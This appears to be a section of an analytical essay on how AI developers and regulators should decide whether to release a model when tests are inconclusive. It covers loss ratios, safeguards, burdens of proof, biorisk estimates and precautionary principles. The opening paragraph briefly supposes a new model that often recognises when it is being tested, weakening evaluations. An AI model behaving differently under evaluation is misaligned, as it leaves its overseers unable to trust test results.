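Suppose a developer put the odds of danger at 1:99 for its last model, but puts them at 1:4 for a new generation that now passes the easy biology tests. The threshold falls from about 0.1 to 0.004. A clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts, which would have been enough for the old model, is no longer enough. Evaluation lag makes this worse, because the tests may lose power just as the developer needs stronger evidence. If the new model often recognises a test, and each campaign now has only a 10% chance of catching the danger, the developer needs 53 failed campaigns instead of seven.

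The formula also determines who carries the burden of proof. When *L* × *O* is greater than 1, the prior odds alone do not justify release, so the developer needs evidence of safety. When it is less than 1, release is the default, and anyone who wants to stop it needs evidence of danger. With a loss ratio of 1,000, the burden shifts at prior odds of 1:1,000. Two people who accept the same principle can therefore adopt different standards, one rule-in and the other rule-out, because they disagree about the odds or the losses.

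A loss ratio of 1,000 requires 99.9% confidence that the model is safe. The rarer the harm, the more testing a developer needs to reach the required confidence. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is safe. If the acceptable harm rate is half the dangerous rate, the developer needs 915 clean prompts when the dangerous rate is 1% and more than 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

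### Safeguards as a middle option

A choice between releasing a model and withholding it leaves out what companies most often do, which is to release it with safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous model released without protection would do harm worth 1,000. Safeguards cost 1 and remove 90% of the risk. A halt costs 50 and removes all of it. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are:

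- **Release without safeguards:** 1,000*p*
- **Release with safeguards:** 1 + 100*p*
- **Halt:** 50

Safeguards have a lower expected loss than an unprotected release when 900*p* is more than 1, which means the probability of danger, *p*, is above about 0.11%. A halt has a lower expected loss than safeguards only when 100*p* is more than 49, which means *p* is above 49%.

| Probability of danger | Release | Safeguards | Halt | Cheapest option |
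|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 50 | Release |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 50 | Safeguards |
| 10% | 100 | 11 | 50 | Safeguards |
| 60% | 600 | 61 | 50 | Halt |

If the only choices were to halt or to release without safeguards, halting would be better at any probability of danger above 5%. Adding safeguards is a better choice than halting between 5% and 49%, and better than an unprotected release between 0.11% and 5%. When evidence is inconclusive, the probability will often fall somewhere between 0.11% and 49%. A developer that cannot tell whether its model is 2% or 20% likely to be dangerous should add safeguards in either case.

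If the harm is larger, at 100,000, safeguards are justified above a probability of roughly 0.001% and a halt above about 0.5%, so a probability of 1%, which justified only safeguards before, now justifies a halt. The thresholds also depend on how well the safeguards work. In the original example, a halt is justified above about 10% if safeguards remove half the risk instead of 90%, and never justified if they remove 99%. A developer that chooses safeguards, the middle option, no longer needs to prove that its model lacks the dangerous capability, but it does need evidence that its safeguards work.

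### Who can produce the evidence

The expense of presenting evidence, as well as the harm from errors, bears on who should carry the burden of proof. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) ask how courts can resolve disputes without wasting money on evidence. In their model, both parties know what the evidence shows, the court sees either all of it or none, and each party will present it if necessary to win. A plaintiff who carries the burden presents the evidence only when it supports her, and the defendant never needs to present any. If the defendant carries the burden, the roles reverse.

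The expected cost of giving the plaintiff the burden is therefore the probability that her claim is true, multiplied by what it costs her to prove it. For the defendant, it is the probability that the claim is false, multiplied by his cost of disproving it. The court should choose whichever is lower. Applied to AI, the developer should carry the burden when

*p* × (outsiders' cost of showing danger) > (1 − *p*) × (developer's cost of showing safety).

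If the probability of danger is 20%, the case for putting the burden on the developer holds when the evidence costs outsiders more than four times what it costs the developer. At 1%, the ratio must exceed 99. A low probability of danger is therefore a reason to leave the burden with those who allege it. Hay and Spier similarly explain that plaintiffs usually carry the burden in court because most people obey the law most of the time. They also describe exceptions for defendants who hold the evidence. In American tax disputes, for example, the taxpayer has to prove his case because he knows his own finances better than the government does.

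AI developers are in much the same position as the taxpayer because, as Wasil argued, they have better access to their own models than any auditor. They also decide what outsiders may see and publish, as METR found at Anthropic. Even with full access, outsiders would still have to search for the relevant evidence. Hay and Spier point out that a party who does not know which of an opponent's files matter may have to go through all of them.

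Under their model, a court can also infer that a defendant was careless if it knows he could have produced reliable proof of his care and he did not. This holds whatever the standard of proof. By the same reasoning, outsiders can draw a negative inference about a developer that has run a positive control but does not publish the result. The inference is weaker than in court, because a company may withhold results to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers.

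Two of Hay and Spier's assumptions fail for AI. Outsiders do not know what the developer's evidence shows, and they cannot supply the rest if the company publishes only the favourable part. Both failures strengthen the case for making developers disclose their results in full. *Preponderance of Evidence*, another economic analysis, allows for imperfect evidence that the parties may distort. It finds that the usual civil standard, combined with ordinary rules on what evidence a court may hear, still gives people the greatest incentive to take care. But it deals with negligence claims after an accident, and the threat of a later claim is a poor substitute for prevention if the accident could kill millions.

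A more serious difficulty is that Hay and Spier assume decisive evidence exists and ask only who should produce it. Perhaps nobody has decisive evidence about what a novice could do with a new model. A developer can run tests more cheaply than anyone else, but it may still be unable to prove that its model lacks a capability. Its better access is a good reason to require it to run the tests, publish the results and let outsiders check them. Whether it should also lose when the results are inconclusive still depends on how much harm each error would do.

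### Disputed probabilities

The calculations above need a prior probability of danger, but experts disagree on what it should be. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on language models and specialised biological tools and found it early-stage and often speculative. It concluded that the models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk. Weak studies are a good reason to distrust a high estimate based on them, but they are not evidence that the probability is low.

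Some researchers have tried to replace the invented numbers with estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus. He starts with the number of people at various levels of training and multiplies it by the shares who could make a virus, would get past the authorities, and would try in a given year. He then factors in the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%, and the number of deaths that would follow.

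Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year without further help from AI. If AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack, he estimates that the chance would rise to 1.0% a year. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths annually, a loss he values at around $100 billion.

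To use these estimates in the three-option calculation, suppose there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) that a new model would have this effect. An unprotected release would then cost $5 billion a year in expectation. Safeguards that removed 90% of the risk would prevent $4.5 billion of that, and a halt could prevent only $0.5 billion more. Withdrawing a leading model would probably cost more than this extra $0.5 billion, so under Righetti's central estimate, strong safeguards are better than a halt.

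His estimates are very uncertain, however. The 90% intervals run from 0.15% to 13% a year for the higher risk and from 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths. At the top of the range for deaths, the harm is about 20 times his central estimate, and a halt might well be worthwhile. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, reviewed the report and gave similar figures, with a median that rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters, using a broader definition that covers any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert expected the annual risk to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if models reached several specified capabilities. The central estimates are surprisingly close, but they all depend on judgements about an event with hardly any precedent.

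Evidence can narrow such disagreements without settling them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result of the trial with novices better than specialists in biosecurity and virology did. After seeing the result and one another's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, and the estimates moved much closer together, though this may partly be because people deferred to the group. The forecasters also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high. A regulator could therefore say in advance how far a given trial result would move its estimate, which would at least limit later disagreement to the starting estimate.

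### Rivals who do not wait

A company that holds back a dangerous model prevents less harm if a competitor releases a similar one. Suppose that in the three-option example, four-fifths of the harm would happen anyway because rivals offer the same help without safeguards. Only 200 of the original 1,000 then depends on the company's decision. Safeguards are justified when the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 0.6%, instead of 0.11%. A halt is never justified, because safeguards already reduce the avoidable harm to at most 20. If the total harm is 100,000, a halt is justified above about 2.5%, instead of 0.5%.

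Each company can make this calculation and decide to carry on, even though they might all prefer that everyone stopped. A regulator whose rules bind every company can count the whole harm as avoidable, so it has grounds for a stricter default than any one company would choose. Those grounds are weaker for a national regulator because, like a single company, it can't make rivals in other countries stop.

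A company may also use the wrong loss ratio. If it bears the full cost of a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, a social loss ratio of 1,000 becomes 100 for the company. At prior odds of 1:4, it would accept a likelihood ratio of 0.04, while the social loss ratio requires 0.004. The wish to survive does not correct this. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own lives should be willing to take larger risks. Its writer was surprised at how easily the model produced such results and calls any figure for an acceptable risk very speculative.

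*Who Can Say No?* (2026) is more hopeful about competition. Hospitals and banks are accountable for the decisions they make with AI, so a developer that can show who checked its system, and who could have stopped it, should win their business. This gives developers a reason to produce evidence voluntarily. But the paper accepts that this works only if buyers, insurers and owners ask for the evidence and act on it. Otherwise the first company to pay for better governance gets nothing in return, and only the law can hold its competitors to the same standard. The incentive is probably also weaker for risks like the novice's virus than for faulty loan decisions, because a bank that buys a model does not suffer when a stranger misuses it.

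### What delay and extinction cost

The loss ratio falls as the benefits lost by restricting a safe system grow, and for the most advanced AI those benefits could be enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

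In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With successful superintelligence they would have about 1,400, because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result relies heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

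The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In these models, the best choice is usually a delay of a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. When the risk is low, the best choice is mostly not to delay. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

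One can also use his daily death toll to argue for waiting. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the eight billion alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who believes the risk is 10%, and that a year's work would halve it, should wait.

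Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader expects people to quote its calculation loosely as support for going faster, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. The reply is that the paper's moral stance is incomplete but could be part of a more plausible view.

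The more important limit for the burden of proof is that these benefits come from superintelligence as a whole. Blocking a model's answers about dangerous viruses, or delaying one release for three months while testers run a trial, gives up only a small part of them. A developer cannot attribute every death from disease to its own safeguards. The argument is much stronger against an indefinite ban on advanced AI, such as would result if regulators demanded proof of safety that nobody knew how to produce.

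Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Those who also count future generations consider extinction far worse, though there is no agreed figure for how much worse. He notes that on such a view even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely. In the three-option example, raising the harm from 100,000 to 100 billion lowers the probability of danger at which halting becomes the better choice from about 0.5% to one in 200 million. No evaluation could show that the probability was lower than that, so the developer would have to stop whatever its tests found.

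If the loss from extinction is unlimited, any probability above zero justifies a halt. But stopping might leave people exposed to some other catastrophe that AI could have prevented. Both errors would then carry an unlimited loss, and the loss ratio would be undefined. Some people conclude that decisions about extinction need rules that don't rely on probabilities. For harms with a limit, such as the damage from an attack on a company's network, the calculation still works with rough numbers, because safeguards have the lowest expected loss over such a wide range of values.

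## Precautionary principles and the objections to them

Expected-loss calculations help little when the potential loss has no limit or nobody can reliably quantify the danger. In such cases, people often turn to precautionary principles, which hold that we should, or at least may, act against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Much of their appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which regulators disregarded as a danger because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

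### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference in the United States. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network publishes, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution* lists this duty separately from the call to act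 under uncertainty. Someone could accept early action and still want the government to justify it.

Only the Wingspread statement moves the burden of proof. Suppose a government wants a developer to add safeguards because its model might help a novice make a virus. Under Rio, the developer cannot object merely because no trial has proved that the model gives such help. But the government still has to show that there is a serious threat and that the safeguards are worth their cost. Until it does, the developer may release the model as it is. Under Wingspread, the developer has to make the case for release, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

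Some critics take the Wingspread rule to mean that a developer must prove absolute safety, which would end most innovation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, because the developer would have to prove safety only up to some threshold. The rule does not set that threshold, so a regulator that adopted it would still have to choose a standard of proof.

The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests that the two sides share the burden. Those who want regulation would first supply some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the developer would then have to provide information about its product. In the novice's case, outside testers might show that a model gives expert advice on failed virology experiments, and the developer would then have to disclose its own tests. Arcuri also points out that the burden affects how much anyone finds out. A company may prefer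 not to look for problems unless it has to show that its product is safe.

### Planning for the worst case

Rio and Wingspread do not specify which precaution to take. Philosophers have tried to fill this gap with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. But it can be excessively cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because 6 is better than 5. If the first scenario has a 99% probability, that option has an expected return of 6.99, compared with 14.9 for the other.

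Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limits maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
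4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The novice's virus plainly meets condition 3, since an epidemic would be unacceptable. It probably meets condition 4, because the path has known steps and Hong and colleagues' trial did not exclude a doubling of the success rate. It is more doubtful that it meets condition 1. Righetti's interval for the annual risk is very wide, but several groups of forecasters gave similar central estimates, so we are not completely ignorant of the risk.

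Whether condition 2 holds depends on what the developer would withhold. Most users would lose nothing they care about if it withheld only detailed help with dangerous viruses, but students, doctors and researchers would lose a great deal if it withheld the whole model. Anyone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases would say that condition 2 fails in the second case. Gardiner's rule therefore supports blocking the dangerous help much more clearly than it supports withholding the whole model.

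Where all four conditions hold, maximin is very strict. Safeguards that remove 90% of the risk still leave an epidemic as the worst outcome, so the rule ranks a release with them no higher than an unprotected one. Safeguards count only if they make an epidemic unrealistic. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgment about how unlikely an outcome must be before it stops being realistic, which brings back the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid.

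*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for favouring such rules, and the reasons have different consequences for testing. One, which it calls ambiguity aversion, is deciding pessimistically because we cannot assign precise probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, giving more weight to bad scenarios even when their probabilities are known. If a large new trial established that the annual risk of an epidemic was exactly 0.5%, someone moved only by ambiguity aversion would no longer have a reason for special caution, but someone moved by risk avoidance would.

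### Proportionate precautions

*There is no core to precaution* disputes that any single rule can capture what precaution is, and points to the varied practices people use in navigation. Daniel Steel takes a middle course, with a general principle that decision-makers adjust to each case. His starting point is close to Rio, in that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. They then have to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence must point to it and which precaution follows. Steel requires these elements to be in proportion, which he defines by two tests:

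- **Consistency:** the rule must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, decision-makers should choose the least costly.

A rule that forbids any decision with a scientifically plausible route to an epidemic would forbid releasing the novice's model without protection. But it might also forbid a halt, because withdrawing the model could plausibly slow work on a vaccine for a natural outbreak. A halt would then fail the consistency test, so its supporters would have to demand stronger evidence before the rule applies or choose a milder precaution. Blocking only the dangerous answers would interfere much less with vaccine work and would probably pass. It also has smaller drawbacks than a halt, so Steel's principle favours this safeguard as long as it achieves the level of safety decision-makers set beforehand.

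Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He reasons that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, and that politicians may delay without good reason because the costs of precautions are immediate while the benefits may arrive only in the distant future. He also relies on the distinction between risk, where probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where nobody can assign them.

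*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which names AI as a possible application, says that removing the worst case causes serious problems of its own if the precaution imposes high risks and costs, eliminates large benefits or creates new uncertain risks. Safeguards on virology advice would probably do none of these things, but an indefinite halt to advanced AI could do all three.

The principles conflict most clearly when tests are inconclusive, cheap safeguards would block most of the dangerous help, and a halt would block all of it.

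| Principle | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Lack of proof is no excuse for omitting cost-effective safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards are not worth their cost |
| Wingspread | Take precautions, unless the developer proves that they are unnecessary | Evidence of safety that meets the chosen standard |
| Gardiner | Halt, if all four conditions hold and an epidemic remains realistic despite the safeguards | Reliable probabilities, or large benefits lost through the halt |
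| Steel | Add safeguards, if they meet the safety target | Evidence that they miss the target |
| Sunstein | Take precautions against the epidemic, with attention to what they cost | Evidence that the precautions create serious risks or remove large benefits |

Gardiner and Steel could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about the risk that remains after safeguards. Under Gardiner's rule, a realistic remaining route to disaster is decisive. Steel's principle allows such a route if it is within the target, so whoever sets the target greatly influences the verdict.

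### Precautions that create risks

The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* presents Sunstein's best-known objection, that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. One of its examples is arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, low levels of arsenic might kill more than 100 people a year, which seems to justify a stricter limit. But a stricter limit could also cause deaths if, for instance, it made public water so expensive that families switched to untested wells. A principle that forbids any risk of death would then forbid both the old limit and the stricter one.

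Sunstein (2003) attributes the precautionary principle's apparent usefulness to "system neglect", in which people focus on the danger a regulation is meant to prevent and overlook the dangers it creates. People could make a similar mistake with AI safeguards. If a company blocks too many biology questions, some researchers may move to downloadable models whose safeguards anyone can remove, and the company will then learn less about attempts at misuse.

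Defenders reply that Sunstein's target is a principle hardly anyone holds. He describes a "strong" version that requires regulation for any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence. Most actual versions apply only to severe harms. The dangers of acting and not acting are also seldom equal, so a precautionary principle can usually be used to distinguish between them. For the remaining cases, Steel's consistency test excludes any rule that forbids the same precaution it requires.

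Steel also looked for excessive precaution in history. He found that in many of the supposed examples, regulators had imposed no rules. Where they had, the rules were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. But long delays in responding to real dangers had repeatedly caused serious and lasting harm. He concludes that regulation tends towards delay, because influential companies gain in the short term while the harms are uncertain or distant.

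This is a good defence of modest precautions such as labels and safeguards. It gives much less support to an indefinite ban on advanced AI. Such a ban would not be limited, would be hard to compare with a label, and could have enormous downsides, in Bostrom's view. Sunstein's objection is therefore stronger against more drastic precautions.

Sunstein also argues that weaker versions, such as Rio's, avoid paralysis only by being trivial, since everyone already agrees that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. But people have often opposed regulation by arguing that nobody had irrefutably proved the link between an activity and a harm. A strict rule-in standard for AI would allow the same reasoning, so Rio's version does exclude an argument that people might want to make.

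### Possible and plausible

Neil Manson (2002) argues that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to justify precautions, because for all we know, any precaution might also lead to a catastrophe in the long run. If possibility were enough, we could neither release AI nor halt it, since a future AI system might be the only way to prevent some other disaster. Manson compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The wager gives no guidance because a different god might instead reward people for following the evidence.

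The usual reply is that a threat must be more than possible. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a version of the principle that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as whether the hypothesis fits what we already know, whether it resembles past cases and how precise it is. He holds that a threat can be plausible even if we think it will almost certainly not happen, so this test is easier to pass than one that requires a high probability.

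The threat model of a novice making a virus passes the plausibility test because it specifies a person, a series of laboratory tasks and the kind of advice that might help with them, all of which testers can examine. A warning that some future system will kill everyone by means nobody can describe fails as stated, though its supporters could try to supply the missing steps. Even under a rule-out standard, then, the test leaves a small burden with whoever warns of a risk, because they have to specify a threat model before the developer has to exclude it.

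A related worry is called Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the harm is big enough, anyone can block anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a large possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously, and compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. It answers the mugging objection by considering who is raising the concern and by noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

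That is a fair answer for the novice's virus, where forecasters' central estimates range from about 0.1% to 1.5% a year. But it depends on the estimates deserving some trust, because a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a low one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that the numbers are imprecise, contested and drawn from expert judgement, but argues that decision-makers have nothing better to work with and that doing nothing is also a choice.

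### Catastrophes that physicists tried to rule out

Physicists have several times tried to rule out a global catastrophe by argument alone. Emil Konopinski, who had helped with the Manhattan Project's early calculations of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, wrote up the argument against it with Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They compared the energy nitrogen nuclei would release by fusing with the energy the hot air would lose through radiation. The losses were always larger, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

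Particle colliders later raised similar fears. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Others feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a black hole. Physicists answered largely by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, often at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

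Cosmic rays are a good natural experiment for collider safety because they are often more energetic than anything in a collider. AI developers have no equally good experiment. Very many people have used earlier models without any known epidemic resulting, but those models are usually weaker than the one a developer wants to release.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), nobody has published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40. But the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself.

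### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this difficulty into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. What we want to know is the probability of the catastrophe, whether or not the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

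P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

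Serious flaws are common enough to make these numbers reasonable. One statistical analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Arguments can go wrong in their theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in the calculations. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

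The collider reviews contained a flaw as well. An influential analysis put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year of running the RHIC. The argument had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

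Ord and colleagues work out what the developer of a machine like the Large Hadron Collider would have to believe about its risk to justify running it. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 comparable safety arguments has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume this without a further argument, and wanted more work before anyone treated the collider's safety report as final.

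This does not show that the collider was dangerous. A mistake in a safety argument does not itself cause a disaster, and the chance of disaster given a mistake could be far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that chance is, but they argue that somebody has to estimate it and that the tiny probability in the report is not a substitute for that estimate.

AI safety arguments start from much larger probabilities, but the possibility of error can still dominate them. Suppose a developer's inability argument puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, perhaps because the testers' elicitation was weak, and a 20% chance that the model is dangerous if so, the total is

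0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%.

In the previous section's example with three options, a release without safeguards was just acceptable at a probability of 0.1%, but safeguards are clearly needed at 2.1%. The correction has little effect on moderate estimates, but it lowers very high ones, because anyone who claims that disaster is almost certain should also allow for a mistake in their own argument.

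A second, independent argument greatly reduces the estimated risk. In the one-in-a-billion example, two equally reliable, independent arguments would both be flawed only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The LHC's physicists reasoned this way, arguing that black holes would decay, that any that did not would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that we can see.

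A developer might similarly combine tests of its model with safeguards and monitoring. These measures are independent only if a mistake in one does not carry over to the others. If testers overlook the kind of advice that novices most need, the people who design the safeguards may not block it and the monitors may not look for it. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate it, with the two teams repeatedly criticizing each other's work.

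Their argument faces the same objection as the precautionary principle, that it could prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply their formula to their own argument, and conclude that even someone who thought the approach was 90% likely to be mistaken should raise the estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

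### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Much of the recent argument about precaution in AI concerns how much evidence governments should have before they regulate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, but the dilemma does not determine how much evidence is enough. Three proposals from 2025 differ in emphasis.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. AI companies have considerable influence over the evidence because they control access to their systems and fund much of the research. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such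 as duties to document systems, report on risks and let outsiders examine them.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more favourable to the phrase. They want scientific understanding to guide AI policy, and policy to speed up the production of evidence. They suggest, among other things, that governments encourage tests before release, require companies to be more open about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. In practice, their proposals overlap heavily with Casper's, and a government could adopt most of either list without deciding whether the novice's virus is a real danger.

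If the evidence stays thin, Casper sees a reason to strengthen the duties on companies, because it may be thin only because nobody has been made to look. Someone who puts more weight on established findings could reply that restrictions adopted on thin evidence are often hard to remove. Both arguments have some force, and evaluation lag makes the choice harder because newly required tests may produce results too late.

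The economist Alan Randall wants a precaution to protect against a threat and also generate information about it. The more information it is likely to produce, the less evidence he thinks people need before adopting it. A developer could, for instance, offer its model's most sensitive biology functions only to verified researchers at first, and study their requests before widening access. This would be far less disruptive than a halt, and the developer would learn something about what the model can do.

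The case for starting with limited access is stronger when a decision is irreversible. When people expect to learn more later, economists assign an extra "option value" to choices that can be undone. A company that restricts a model now can still release it next year, but it cannot recall a model it has made downloadable. Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime. A three-month delay in which nobody runs a useful trial gives up the model's benefits without adding any evidence.

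Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, would put more of the effort into defenses outside the model. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They object in particular to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. For the novice's virus, resilience could mean stricter checks by companies that sell DNA, earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production.

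These measures are useful even if the threat model is wrong, since they also protect against natural epidemics and attackers who use no AI. They do not require anyone to prove what a model can do. But they take years to build, while a developer may have to decide about a release within weeks. Until the defences exist, the developer still needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Resilience is also least reassuring against harms that spread faster than people can respond.

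## How AI companies act when they cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models without knowing whether those models had crossed a capability threshold. Their written policies differ, but in practice they have followed much the same procedure:

1. The company runs quick tests, many of them automated, on a new model.
2. The scores, or the judgement of experts, leave it unable to exclude a dangerous capability.
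3. It adds the safeguards that the threshold calls for, although it has not established that the model crossed it.
4. It continues testing, sometimes after the release.
5. It confirms that the model has the capability, or finds that it does not and relaxes the safeguards.

Under a strict rule-in standard, the company would skip the third step.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, the company released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model requires ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

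Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied ASL-3 protections before it knew whether they were required. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to give its next leading model the higher protections even if tests had not yet shown they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

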